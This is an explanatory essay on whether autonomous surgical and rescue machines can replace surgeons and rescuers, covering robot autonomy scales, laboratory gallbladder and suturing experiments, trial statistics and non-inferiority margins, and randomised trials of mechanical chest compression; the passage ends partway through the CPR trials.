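# Whether a machine that performs the same tasks can replace a surgeon or a rescuer

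## The question and the terms needed to answer it

To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon frees the cystic duct and the cystic artery, the two small tubes that connect the organ to the rest of the body, closes each with clips, and cuts between the clips. Surgeons in the United States remove more than 750,000 gallbladders a year (Sungyun Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026, *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*). Suppose a machine puts every clip where a competent surgeon would, closes it with the same force, and makes each cut in the same place and at the same moment. Does that mean the machine can replace the surgeon? The same question arises in disaster rescue, where a machine might lift rubble, or press on the chest of a person whose heart has stopped, just as a trained rescuer would.

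The first robotic operations were brain biopsies in 1985. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) traces autonomous surgery back to 1991 and PROBOT, a robot that cut away prostate tissue. In 1993 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, cleared its first surgical robot, which positioned the surgeon's camera. Between 2012 and 2018 the share of general surgery that used a robot rose from 1.8 to 15.1 per cent. But surgeons steer most of the robots in use today, so those robots do not replace them.

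The simplest argument for replacement has three lines:

1. The machine performs the role's mechanical tasks identically.
2. Whatever performs those tasks identically does all that the role requires.
3. So the machine is an adequate substitute for the person who holds the role.

The argument works only if "those tasks" in line 2 are the same tasks that line 1 is about. Keeping them the same is hard because "identically", "all that the role requires" and "adequate" each have more than one meaning.

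### Tasks, roles and substitutes

A *task* is a piece of work with a stated start, end and test of success. Clipping the cystic duct starts when the duct lies free, ends when the clips are shut, and succeeds if no bile leaks. In rescue, raising a concrete slab by twenty centimetres with an inflatable lifting bag is also a task. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) defines a gesture as the smallest meaningful interaction of an instrument with tissue, and a complete task as a coordinated sequence of gestures. A *mechanical task* is a task that someone has specified by movements or forces alone, without specifying whether or when to perform it. Line 1 is about mechanical tasks.

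*Functional equivalence* makes "identically" more exact. It means that the machine produces the same outputs as a person from the same inputs, over a stated range of cases. People who accept this definition can still disagree about a machine if one counts its movements as the output and another counts what happens to the patient. In a randomised trial of eye surgery, surgeons peeled a very thin membrane off the retina either by hand or with a robot. Sungyun Yang and colleagues report that success was comparable and small injuries to the retina did not differ notably, but the peeling took 4 minutes 55 seconds with the robot and 1 minute 20 seconds without it. Someone who cares only about the state of the eye afterwards would call the two methods equivalent, but someone who also counts the time an instrument spends inside the eye would not. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous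 Surgical Robotics*, a systematic review, lists technical performance, quality of movement, safety and clinical validity as separate measures, and concludes that no single metric covers them.

The range of cases matters as much as the choice of output. Suppose the clipping machine matches surgeons on five hundred gallbladders of ordinary anatomy. It is then functionally equivalent to them for ordinary gallbladders, but we don't know how it would perform in an *exceptional case*, where the usual steps would be wrong or insufficient. A patient with a second, unexpected duct would be one example. Likewise, a drone may mark the same heat sources as a trained observer over open ground in dry weather, but we don't know whether it would do so over dense forest until someone tests it there.

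A *role* is a position, such as surgeon or rescuer, with its tasks, decisions, duties to others and accountability. The surgeon who clips the duct has usually also advised the patient on whether to have the operation, and must deal with any leak. The leader of a rescue team chooses which collapsed building to search first and when to pull the crew out. *Accountability* means having to explain an action, and that one can face blame, sanctions or a demand for compensation because of it. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends describing a clinical robot in four respects: what the robot can sense, plan or execute; what the software can recommend; how far the work can proceed without continuous human input; and who sets the goals, approves risky actions, overrides the system and remains accountable. Line 2 is close to obvious if a role requires only sensing and execution, but it needs a separate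 argument if the role also includes setting goals, approving risky actions and being accountable.

*Judgement* is deciding what the situation is, what matters in it, and whether to begin, change or stop a course of action. A surgeon uses judgement to recognise that the tube between the jaws of the clip applier is the common bile duct, which drains the liver and must stay intact, and to take the instrument away. A rescuer uses it to recognise that the slab over a trapped person also props up the floor above, and to leave the slab in place. Sungyun Yang and colleagues argue that full autonomy in eye surgery is difficult less because of the action than because the machine must assess the surrounding anatomy and then make a decision.

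The argument can fail if "tasks" means different things in its two lines. If the tasks are only mechanical, engineers can test line 1 in a laboratory, but line 2 then implies that a surgeon's decisions, duties and accountability add nothing to the clipping and cutting. If the tasks also include judgement, line 2 becomes much more plausible, but line 1 becomes a far larger claim, because the machine must now match the surgeon's choices about when not to cut, including in exceptional cases that may occur once in a thousand operations. Defenders of matched performance can fairly reply that stopping is an output like any other, so a machine that stops whenever a good surgeon would has matched the judgement too, whatever goes on inside it. A critic can grant this and still hold that accountability is not an output, because it concerns who has to answer for the cut, which is still unsettled even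 if the cut is perfect.

An *adequate substitute* is a replacement good enough to hold the role, and whether a machine qualifies depends on the alternative. Where the alternative is a competent surgeon in a well-staffed hospital, the standard is high, and researchers often test for *non-inferiority*, which means that a new method is worse than the old one by no more than a margin fixed in advance. Many patients have no such alternative. Sungyun Yang and colleagues describe stroke patients in rural America who lose valuable time travelling to a large centre before anyone can pull the clot from a brain artery, and they cite an estimate that the world needs about 143 million more operations a year than it gets. For these patients, the right comparison may be with the help available to them, and a robot somewhat worse than the best specialist could be adequate. So could a tracked robot that searches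 a gas-filled basement no rescuer may enter. Line 3 can therefore be true where line 2 is false, because a machine can do less than the role requires and still do more than anyone else available.

### Teleoperated and autonomous machines

A machine may match a surgeon's movements because a surgeon is controlling it. A person moves a *teleoperated* machine from a distance and makes all the decisions. An *autonomous* machine chooses and carries out its own actions within a stated range, with or without a supervisor. The da Vinci, the most widely used surgical robot, is teleoperated. The surgeon sits at a console, and the arms beside the patient reproduce each of the surgeon's movements.

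The surgeon can be a few metres or many miles from the patient. WSVN's *66-year-old man undergoes groundbreaking remote robotic surgery near Orlando* (2026) describes how the surgeon Vipul Patel operated from a hospital 35 miles away to remove a patient's prostate. A second surgeon stayed with the patient, according to UA.News' *Florida surgeon removes patient’s prostate from 35 miles away*, which relays a report in the Guardian. The FDA had given permission to study the system, which is not the same as clearing it for general use.

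Teleoperation also lets researchers test a machine's body without testing its judgement. Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery*, steered a commercial humanoid, the Unitree G1, as it held the camera for a surgeon operating on a cadaver's sphenoid sinus, a cavity deep behind the nose. They tested whether a humanoid could meet the physical demands of assisting, while the operator met what they called the cognitive demands "for now". In *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026), a teleoperated humanoid completed two gallbladder removals in live pigs. These experiments are relevant to line 1 of the argument, but they don't test a machine's judgement, since people supplied all of it. Newspaper readers could easily miss this difference. Curl (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors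 Present in Medical Breakthrough*, explains only beneath the headline that skilled surgeons controlled the robots remotely.

### The scale of surgical autonomy

Many machines fall between a steered instrument and an independent operator. Guang-Zhong Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed a six-level scale for classifying them in *Medical robotics*. The scale runs from a robot that follows an operator's commands to one that needs no human intervention, according to Western University (2017), where one of the co-authors taught. Lee and colleagues adapted the scale to surgery as follows.

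| Level | What the surgeon does | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Everything | Nothing; there is no robot | Hand-held instruments |
| 1, robot assistance | Controls every movement, directly and continuously | Filters tremor, tracks tools or restricts motion | da Vinci |
| 2, task autonomy | Selects the task and supplies the information for it | Runs preprogrammed actions for that task | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet |
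| 3, conditional autonomy | Chooses or revises a plan | Proposes plans for the individual patient and carries out the approved one | TSolution One, which mills bone in hip and knee surgery |
| 4, high-level autonomy | Approves the plan and supervises | Selects the best plan, carries it out and makes minor changes | None cleared by 2023 |
| 5, full autonomy | May supervise or step in | Plans and operates without approval, and copes with all complications | None cleared by 2023 |

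*Handover* means that a machine passes control to a person when it reaches its limits. By definition, a level 4 robot may prompt the surgeon to take over when its uncertainty grows too large, but it must be able to finish the operation if the surgeon does not.

Lee and colleagues used this scale to review the surgical robots that the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023. They screened 37,981 records and found 49 robots, of which 42 (86 per cent) were at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher. The robots at level 3 mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. Only 19 of the 49 robots came with data from clinical testing, including all three at level 3 and 13 of the 42 at level 1. A single researcher screened the records, so another might have counted slightly different devices as surgical robots, though hardly enough to change the overall pattern.

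Clearance is weak evidence that a robot equals a surgeon. To market 44 of the 49 robots, manufacturers had to show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale, but did not have to show that the robot matches a person. Lee and colleagues explain that the safeguard for robots at levels 2 and 3 is the surgeon, who reviews the robot's proposed actions and decides which automated actions it should carry out.

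Other authors place the same kinds of machine at different levels. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put laser eye surgery at level 4 because, once the surgeon has set the parameters and docked the eye, the lasers cut the flap and reshape the cornea as a programmed sequence. They put bone milling at level 4 for the same reason. They call pacemakers and implanted defibrillators level 5 "in all but name", since these devices act on the patient for years with no clinician in the loop. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* assigns level 2 to dental robots that prepare the bone and place an implant by themselves under supervision. A machine that cuts bone to an approved plan can therefore be rated level 2, 3 or 4, depending on the author. Authors also differ on the da Vinci. *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence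 in robotic surgery* counts it as level 0, which fits Western University's account of the lowest level, whereas Lee and colleagues reserve level 0 for surgery without a robot.

Much of this disagreement is about what to measure. Gumbs and colleagues look at whether a hand or a machine alters the tissue, while Lee and colleagues look at who makes and selects the plan. A laser that runs the surgeon's own settings seems to fall well short of level 4 on Lee and colleagues' definitions. Their criterion is more useful for the question of replacement because it takes judgement into account. A defender of line 1 can still use Gumbs and colleagues' point that surgeons have for years let machines permanently change a patient's body, at least where a person has fixed the plan and the range of cases is narrow. Gumbs and colleagues themselves do not argue for replacing surgeons, and want the surgeon to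 keep final clinical authority at every step.

### Autonomous surgery in late 2026

Surgeons still control operations in hospitals, Nordqvist (2026) reported in September in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance*, an October review, likewise places most robots in clinical use at the lower levels of autonomy. It also notes that researchers increasingly ascribe autonomy to single tasks and subtasks, and seldom to a whole procedure.

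Laboratory robots are further ahead. A Johns Hopkins robot has carried out the clipping and cutting by itself on eight gallbladders outside the body. Kilmer and colleagues had a robot cut eight tumours out of hydrogel model kidneys, with a person checking each updated plan. All 77 cuts left a margin of other tissue around the tumour, as cancer surgeons want, and the margin differed from the planned 6 millimetres by 1.61 millimetres on average. However, gel kidneys do not reproduce a living patient's bleeding or breathing, and Kilmer and colleagues describe autonomous surgery as largely confined to academic research. Sungyun Yang and colleagues rate work on a steerable needle among the most advanced. The needle automatically reached targets deep in the lung, was accurate enough for clinical purposes in living subjects, and outperformed humans in tissue outside the body.

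Petrella and Rizzo (2026) state in *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* that nobody has reported a clinical investigation of autonomous surgical AI on humans. Their evidence includes a 2023 scoping review, which found that all 129 studies it covered were preclinical but does not cover the years since. Their statement also does not apply to every machine that cuts by itself, because bone-milling and dental robots operate on patients, following a plan that a person has approved while a person watches.

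Sungyun Yang and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that nobody had yet reached the top of the scale. They expect progress to differ between parts of the body. They think automation is close in blood vessels, which constrain an instrument to a few simple motions along a path that x-rays can show. Bone is rigid and easy to track, but the soft organs of the abdomen shift and deform as the surgeon works. There, they expect robots to take over well-defined subtasks first, such as holding the camera steady, while a surgeon approves each one.

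## What it takes to show that a machine performs identically

Line 1 of the argument for replacement is that the machine performs the role's mechanical tasks identically. This could mean that the machine and the surgeon did the same thing in every observed case, or that they would do the same thing in every possible case. An experiment can establish the first claim directly, but testers can watch only some of the machine's operations, so they have to infer the second. Patients rely on the second claim, because nobody has yet tested the machine on them.

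Two hypothetical surgeons, Ames and Boyd, have each removed a thousand gallbladders from patients with ordinary anatomy, and their records match down to the position of the clips. In each surgeon's next patient, a small duct that drains part of the liver runs through the place where a surgeon expects only the cystic duct and the cystic artery. Ames notices the extra tube, stops, and asks for an x-ray of the ducts. Boyd mistakes it for a strand of tissue and cuts it. The surgeons differed in this way throughout their first thousand operations, but those operations could not have revealed it because none of the patients had an extra duct.

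Even a longer record might not include an abnormal duct. If one patient in a thousand has one, the chance that a run of a thousand patients includes none is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. To tell Ames from Boyd, it would be quicker to show both of them recordings of abnormal ducts and ask what they would do.

Hospitals trust surgeons on finite records, so defenders of matched performance can fairly ask why a machine should have to show more. Part of the answer is that a hospital knows more about Boyd than his record. He has studied anatomy, passed examinations and worked for years beside senior surgeons, and most people with that training notice odd ducts, though Boyd does not. A machine has no such background. Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, point out that the usual measures of a surgeon's skill, such as years of practice,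 make no sense for an autonomous system. They also doubt that a measurement that reflects quality in people must do so in machines. A thousand matching operations are therefore weaker evidence about a machine than about a surgeon, unless the testers know enough about how the machine works to make up the difference.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used an imaginary machine to argue that how a system produces its behaviour matters. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. That view grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which.

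A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite. Programmers list and store every conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints that conversation's second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three sentences and prints the fourth. It can continue for the whole hour without a foolish reply, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance.

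Block concludes that behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system is intelligent, because some kinds of processing, such as looking up stored replies, rule intelligence out. He allows that Martians might think by quite different means from a human brain. He also extends the argument to robots. If sense organs have limited resolution, only finitely many sequences of sensations can occur in a given time, and programmers could in principle store a suitable movement for each. A surgical robot of this kind would store a movement for every sequence of images that a camera could record inside the abdomen.

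This example does not refute line 1. By construction, the stored table has a good response to every possible input, so the surgical version would stop at the abnormal duct just as Ames does. It would be functionally equivalent to her in all cases, and someone who cares only about outputs could agree with Block about intelligence and still let the machine operate. Block does undermine the inference from matched behaviour to a capacity such as understanding anatomy. People normally use that inference to predict unobserved cases from observed ones. Ames has clipped the right duct a thousand times, so they conclude that she understands the anatomy and will recognise an odd duct. If a table produced the thousand correct operations, we can't infer any understanding from them, and the next patient is safe only if somebody stored the right entry.

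Block says his argument requires only that such a machine be logically possible, even if nobody could build it. His opponents were offering a definition of intelligence, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. He also calculates how much the machine would have to cover. If there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation takes a hundred of them, there are 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

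That answer works for definitions, but the reply has more force when someone must decide about an actual robot, and there it supports the view that matched performance is enough. If no store could hold all the cases, a machine that copes with a very large and varied set of new ones must be doing something more general than looking them up, so its success is evidence that it will cope with the next case too. But Block also suggests that a fairly small store and some tricks might do as well as most people in a conversation of ordinary length. The strength of the reply therefore depends on how varied the test was. A thousand ordinary gallbladder removals might require little more than one set of movements with small adjustments.

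*Behaviorism and psychologism: Why Block's argument against behaviorism is unsound* objects to Block's argument on different grounds. It holds that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. On that view, good enough tests of behaviour would settle whether a machine is intelligent without anyone looking inside it. Testers of surgical robots still have a practical reason to look inside, because knowing what a robot learned from helps them choose unusual cases to test.

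### Eight gallbladders outside the body

The Johns Hopkins robot that clipped and cut by itself illustrates what a test can establish. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) fitted a da Vinci, a robot that a surgeon normally steers, with two neural networks, one to plan and one to move. According to the summary *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the planning network receives the five most recent images from the endoscope (the camera inside the body) every three seconds. It outputs the next task in words, such as placing the second clip on the left tube, and a flag for whether something needs correcting. If so, it also outputs a corrective instruction, such as moving the right arm to the right, which goes to the movement network instead of the task. The movement network combines the instruction it receives with images from the endoscope and from cameras on the instruments to generate roughly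 the next two seconds of motion.

Both networks learned by imitation. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the recordings, which include more than 18,000 demonstrations totaling about 20 hours, on 34 pig gallbladders still attached to the liver. In about 5,200 demonstrations, the operator deliberately started with an instrument in the wrong place and then recovered, so that the robot could learn to correct mistakes. To get many demonstrations from one organ, the operators used clips that did not latch and did not fully close the scissors until the last repetition.

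The robot described in Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* learned mostly from one person who was not a surgeon, though the article gives the impression that it learned from videos of surgeons. Hansen and colleagues explain that two research assistants without clinical posts made the recordings after training by a surgical resident, and their figures show that one of them made about 94 per cent of the demonstrations. That person may have handled the instruments very well, but comparing the robot with this teacher would not show that it equals a competent surgeon.

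The clipping and cutting consist of 17 actions. The robot grasps the neck of the gallbladder, puts three clips on the left tube and cuts it, then puts three clips on the right tube and cuts that. The instrument returns to its starting position after each clip or cut, which accounts for eight of the actions. Kim and colleagues tested the robot on eight gallbladders it had not been trained on, and it completed all 17 actions on each one without human correction.

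*SRT-H* describes several mistakes by the robot: the clip applier went for both tubes at once, it overshot its target, and the grasper missed the gallbladder. Each time, the planning network issued a correction. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* gives that network's accuracy as 97 per cent for the next task, 95 per cent for the flag and 70 per cent for the corrective instruction. The team regards small, recoverable mistakes as unavoidable and designs the robot to recover from them. Surgeons also miss and try again, so these mistakes count against the robot only if "identical" means that the instrument must follow the same path as well as produce the same result.

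The team compared the robot with only one expert surgeon. They modified the instruments to go through the motions without clipping or cutting, so that both could work on the same organs. The robot took nearly 41 per cent longer than the surgeon, but moved its instruments a shorter distance and more smoothly. It is hard to conclude much from either result. Nagy and Haidegger note that time is a less reliable guide to quality in a machine than in a person, and that distance travelled and jerkiness may not mean the same for both.

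The experiment also left out much of what makes the operation difficult. Organs outside the body do not bleed or move with the patient's breathing. A person had to free the duct and artery before the robot started, and people loaded the clips and changed the tools. The robot did not detach the gallbladder from the liver. ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*, despite its headline, adds that the cameras on the instruments are too bulky for the small openings of keyhole surgery. The team did stain some tissue with red dye to imitate blood, and the robot still worked well, though its training had not included tissue that looked like this. This is modest evidence that the robot does more than repeat what it has stored, but the dye did not test whether it could cope with blood flowing from a cut artery and hiding the view.

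The training data are the most revealing evidence on Ames and Boyd's problem. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10 per cent of the organs because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct or branched. They also named the tasks by position, using "left tube" for what is typically the cystic duct and "right tube" for what is typically the artery. The robot therefore had no demonstration of what to do when the left tube is something else. Its eight successes cannot show whether it would then stop, as Ames did, or cut, no matter how the team picked the test organs.

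### Stitching in live animals

An older experiment, reported in 2022, came closer to real surgery in one respect, because the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sewed together two ends of small intestine through keyhole openings in living pigs. The robot generated plans, the operator chose one, and the robot carried it out. STAR relied on a special endoscope with 3D imaging and on markers that glowed in near-infrared light, whereas SRT-H works from ordinary video.

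*The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that STAR, tested on four animals, placed and spaced its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons. *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* adds that STAR placed 66.28 per cent of the stitches correctly at the first attempt, so about one in three needed another try. Whether STAR matched the surgeons therefore depends on whether one counts attempts or judges the finished seam.

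*Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* concludes from this line of work that the remaining question is where autonomy is useful, since supervised robots can equal or surpass experts in precision and consistency. That seems right for evenly spaced stitches under supervision, but results from four pigs under controlled conditions are little evidence of how often a seam would leak in patients.

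Other teams have since moved to live animals. *The surgeon's third hand* (2025), an announcement by the Chinese University of Hong Kong, claims the first automation of several surgical tasks in a living animal, by a robot guided by vision alone. The Johns Hopkins team has not yet moved to live animals. Axel Krieger, one of its leaders, said in Medical Design Briefs' *Autonomous Surgery* that the tissue used so far came from a butcher's shop and that live animals were the next step.

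### How many operations without a failure

The robot succeeded in all eight cases, but its true failure rate could still be high. If it fails in a proportion *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^n. A robot that failed one time in ten would still succeed on all eight gallbladders 43 per cent of the time, since 0.9^8 ≈ 0.43.

To find the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible, statisticians usually ask which value of *p* would make the unbroken run so lucky that it had only a 5 per cent chance. Setting (1 − *p*)^n = 0.05 and solving gives

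*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a robot completes eight trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is 31 per cent. The result is therefore compatible with a robot that almost never fails and with one that fails in nearly a third of cases.

Counting actions instead of organs does not lower the upper bound on the risk to a patient. The robot completed 17 actions on each of eight organs, and 136 successes without a failure give an upper bound of 2.2 per cent per action. But a patient needs all 17 actions to go well, and if each fails 2.2 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one fails is again 31 per cent.

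Surgeons rarely cause the injury they most fear in this operation, damage to the main bile duct. When they do, it is more often because they misread the anatomy than because their hand slipped. Commonly quoted rates for keyhole surgery are about three to five injuries per thousand operations, though they vary with the patients and with what counts as an injury. By the same formula, a machine would have to complete about 600 operations without an injury to rule out a rate above five per thousand, and about 1,000 to rule out a rate above three per thousand. If the true human rate is lower, the machine would need to complete more.

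Even a good machine could easily fail this test. One with a true injury rate of 0.3 per cent, better than the 0.5 per cent it has to beat, would have only about a one in six chance of completing 600 operations without an injury. If one injury occurs, the testers need about 950 operations in total to rule out a rate above 0.5 per cent. A machine does have the advantage that one robot's operations are evidence about every robot with the same hardware and software, at least until the manufacturer retrains it, while Ames's operations are evidence only about Ames.

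The Johns Hopkins team could not close the gap by testing the machine on 592 more pig gallbladders. The formula applies only if the test cases are like a random sample of the cases the machine will be used on, and pig organs on a bench are not a sample of patients. People usually have their gallbladders out because of stones or inflammation, which can scar the tissue and make the tubes hard to tell apart. Living patients also bleed and breathe. On their five-step scale of realism, Nagy and Haidegger put soft tissue outside the body one step below the top, which they reserve for surroundings with all the movements of a living body.

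What counts as a failure also differs. On the bench, it is an action that the robot does not complete, whereas a patient's bile duct injury may be discovered only days later, through a leak or jaundice, which an organ outside the body cannot develop. In the training recordings, a clamp closed the open end of the cystic duct, which suggests that the organs did not include its junction with the main bile duct. If the test organs also lacked this junction, the robot had no main bile duct to injure. Six hundred successes would then show that it can reliably clip and cut two exposed tubes, but would put no upper limit on its rate of bile duct injury.

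### Choosing how much worse is acceptable

Comparing how often a machine and surgeons injure patients is fair only if they treat similar cases. Nagy and Haidegger note that an expert may have a higher death rate than a beginner because the expert accepts sicker patients. Similarly, a robot that received only straightforward cases could cause fewer injuries than surgeons and still be no better. Researchers can make the groups similar by assigning patients at random to the robot or to a surgeon.

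They then have to decide what result would count as a match. Finding no statistically significant difference is not enough, because a small trial will usually find none even if the difference is large. In a non-inferiority trial, the researchers set a margin of, say, 0.2 percentage points and calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of differences that fits the data reasonably well. They call the machine non-inferior if even the worst difference in that range is smaller than the margin. An equivalence trial, such as the CIRC trial of machine chest compressions, has a margin on both sides, so the machine may be neither much worse nor much better. Non-inferiority is the natural choice for bile duct injury, since a machine that injured fewer patients would be acceptable.

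A narrow margin demands a very large trial. If *p* is the injury rate in both groups and Δ is the margin, the usual approximation for the number of patients in each group is

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ².

The 1.96 comes from the 95 per cent confidence interval, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance that the trial succeeds if the machine and the surgeons perform equally well. The table assumes that surgeons have an injury rate of 0.4 per cent. Its last column also assumes that the machine performs all 750,000 gallbladder removals in the United States each year and is worse than the surgeons by the full margin.

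| Margin (percentage points) | Injury rate at the margin | Patients in each group | Extra injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6% | about 15,600 | 1,500 |
| 0.4 | 0.8% | about 3,900 | 3,000 |
| 1.0 | 1.4% | about 600 | 7,500 |

A machine that injures almost three and a half times as many patients as surgeons do could still qualify as non-inferior in a trial of ordinary size if the margin is one percentage point. A finding of non-inferiority therefore means little unless the reader knows the margin.

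The researchers who design a trial normally propose the margin, often together with the manufacturer that pays for the trial. An ethics committee reviews the plan, and a regulator can reject the margin if the manufacturer wants approval for the machine. The researchers can calculate how many patients a margin requires, but they cannot choose the margin by statistics alone, because the choice depends on how much extra harm is acceptable in exchange for what the machine offers. A shorter operation might justify very little extra harm, while surgery for people who would otherwise have none might justify much more. The manufacturer benefits from a wide margin because it makes the trial cheaper, but the extra injuries fall on patients, who may have had no say in the choice.

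Even a strict margin applies only to the average over all patients. Suppose a robot matches surgeons on ordinary anatomy but, like Boyd, cuts every abnormal duct, and that one patient in a thousand has such a duct. If surgeons always noticed these ducts, the robot would raise the injury rate by 0.1 percentage points, which is within the strictest margin in the table. With 15,600 patients in each group, the robot would meet about 16 abnormal ducts, cut all of them, and might still pass. To detect this failure, researchers would have to recruit extra patients with abnormal anatomy and set a separate margin for them.

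## When the same task gives a different result

Even if a machine performs a mechanical task at least as well as a competent person, the patient may fare worse. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly with machines that compress the chest during cardiac arrest, in five randomised trials with more than 12,000 patients.

In cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood. A rescuer can keep some blood flowing to the brain and heart by pushing hard and fast on the breastbone. These compressions are the core of cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). In some patients the heart muscle is quivering chaotically, and an electric shock from a defibrillator can restore a normal rhythm. In the others a shock is useless, and the crew can only continue compressions, breaths and drugs.

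Few medical tasks look better suited to a machine than chest compressions. *Mechanical CPR* (Poole, Couper and colleagues, 2018) sets out the targets: a depth of 5 to 6 centimetres and a rate of 100 to 120 compressions a minute, with as few interruptions as possible. People often miss these targets. In one analysis of 9,136 patients, only 45 per cent received compressions of the recommended depth. One reason is fatigue. According to *Part 7* (2025), the American Heart Association's guideline on basic life support, compressions start getting shallower after 90 to 120 seconds.

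The trials used two machines. The LUCAS drives a piston onto the breastbone 102 times a minute, to a depth of 5.3 centimetres in all but the smallest chests, so it meets the targets for both rate and depth for as long as it runs. The AutoPulse tightens a band around the whole chest 80 times a minute, reducing the chest's height by a fifth. It is just as regular, but its movement is not the one the guidelines specify for people. Line 1 of the argument for replacement is therefore true of the LUCAS if "output" means the movement. It could be true of the AutoPulse only if "output" means a later effect, such as blood flow.

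### Five trials of chest compression

The table gives the results Poole and colleagues report for people whose hearts stopped outside hospital. "Good recovery" means that the patient survived without severe brain damage.

| Trial | Machine | Patients analysed | Survival, by hand and by machine | Good recovery, by hand and by machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallstrom, 2006 | AutoPulse | 1,071 (767 for the results shown) | 9.9% and 5.8% | 7.5% and 3.1% |
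| Smekal, 2011 | LUCAS | 149 | 10% and 8% | not given |
| CIRC, 2014 | AutoPulse | 4,231 | 11.0% and 9.4% | 48.1% and 44.4% of survivors |
| LINC, 2014 | LUCAS | 2,589 | 9.2% and 9.0% | 7.3% and 8.1% |
| PARAMEDIC, 2015 | LUCAS | 4,470 | 7% and 6% | 6% and 5% |

Survival means leaving hospital alive, except in PARAMEDIC, which counted patients alive after 30 days.

Al Hallstrom, of the University of Washington, and his colleagues randomised ambulance stations in the United States and Canada to perform CPR with the AutoPulse or by hand. Their main measure, survival four hours after the emergency call, hardly differed between the groups, at 29.5 per cent by hand and 28.5 per cent by machine. Later results were worse for the machine. According to Patient Care Online's *Mixed Message for Automated vs. Manual CPR*, the trial's independent monitoring board recommended stopping enrolment early because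 the machine was not improving four-hour survival and might be harming patients later.

The difference in good recovery is large, but it is based on few people. *Advanced and Invasive Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation (CPR) Techniques*, a review, reports that 373 patients were treated by hand and 394 by machine, so the percentages correspond to about 28 good recoveries in the first group and 12 in the second. The review also notes that the trial was too small for its secondary results to be reliable. Trials that stop early because of a bad result also tend to exaggerate it. The manufacturer paid for the trial, according to the review, but a manufacturer has no reason to want this result. In *Automated Chest Compression Devices*, the cardiologist John DiMarco (2006) concluded from the trial that even a device that makes "perfect physiological sense" may not improve outcomes.

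CIRC tested the AutoPulse again, at three American and two European sites, and randomised individual patients after the crew had started compressions by hand. It was an equivalence trial that compared the odds of survival, which are the number of survivors divided by the number of deaths. An odds ratio of 1 means the odds are the same with the machine as by hand. The researchers would call the two methods equivalent if the whole confidence interval for the odds ratio lay between 0.69 and 1.44.

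If 11.0 per cent of patients survive with manual compressions, the lower limit, an odds ratio of 0.69, means that 7.9 per cent survive with the machine, and the upper limit, 1.44, means that 15.1 per cent do. At the lower limit, 31 more patients in every thousand would die. The American Heart Association estimates that American ambulance crews treat about 356,000 adults a year for cardiac arrest outside hospital. If every crew used the machine and its effect were at the lower limit, about 11,000 more of these patients would die each year. Poole and colleagues object that the range includes both significant harm and significant benefit.

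*Manual vs. integrated automatic load-distributing band CPR with equal survival* (Wik, Olsen and colleagues, 2014) reports an odds ratio of 1.06, well inside the range, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.37. On the same conversion to percentages, that interval allows anything from 17 fewer survivors per thousand to about 35 more. The figure of 1.06 is adjusted for age, place, heart rhythm and whether anyone saw the collapse, and also for the researchers having looked at the data during the trial. In the raw numbers, 196 of 2,099 patients survived with the machine and 233 of 2,132 with manual CPR, an odds ratio of about 0.84, which favours manual CPR. Some adjustment was reasonable, since 24 per cent of the manual group and only 21 per cent of the machine group started with a rhythm that a shock could treat. But a result that changes direction under adjustment is weaker evidence of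 equivalence than the title's "equal survival" suggests.

The two large LUCAS trials tested whether the machine was better than manual compressions, and neither found that it was. In LINC, 23.7 per cent of patients survived four hours with manual compressions and 23.6 per cent with the machine, and the data rule out a difference of much more than three percentage points either way. PARAMEDIC came closest to ordinary practice. Its researchers randomised British ambulances, and each patient received the treatment assigned to the first trial ambulance to arrive. It was also the only one of the four larger trials without manufacturer funding. The adjusted odds ratio for survival was 0.86, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 1.15.

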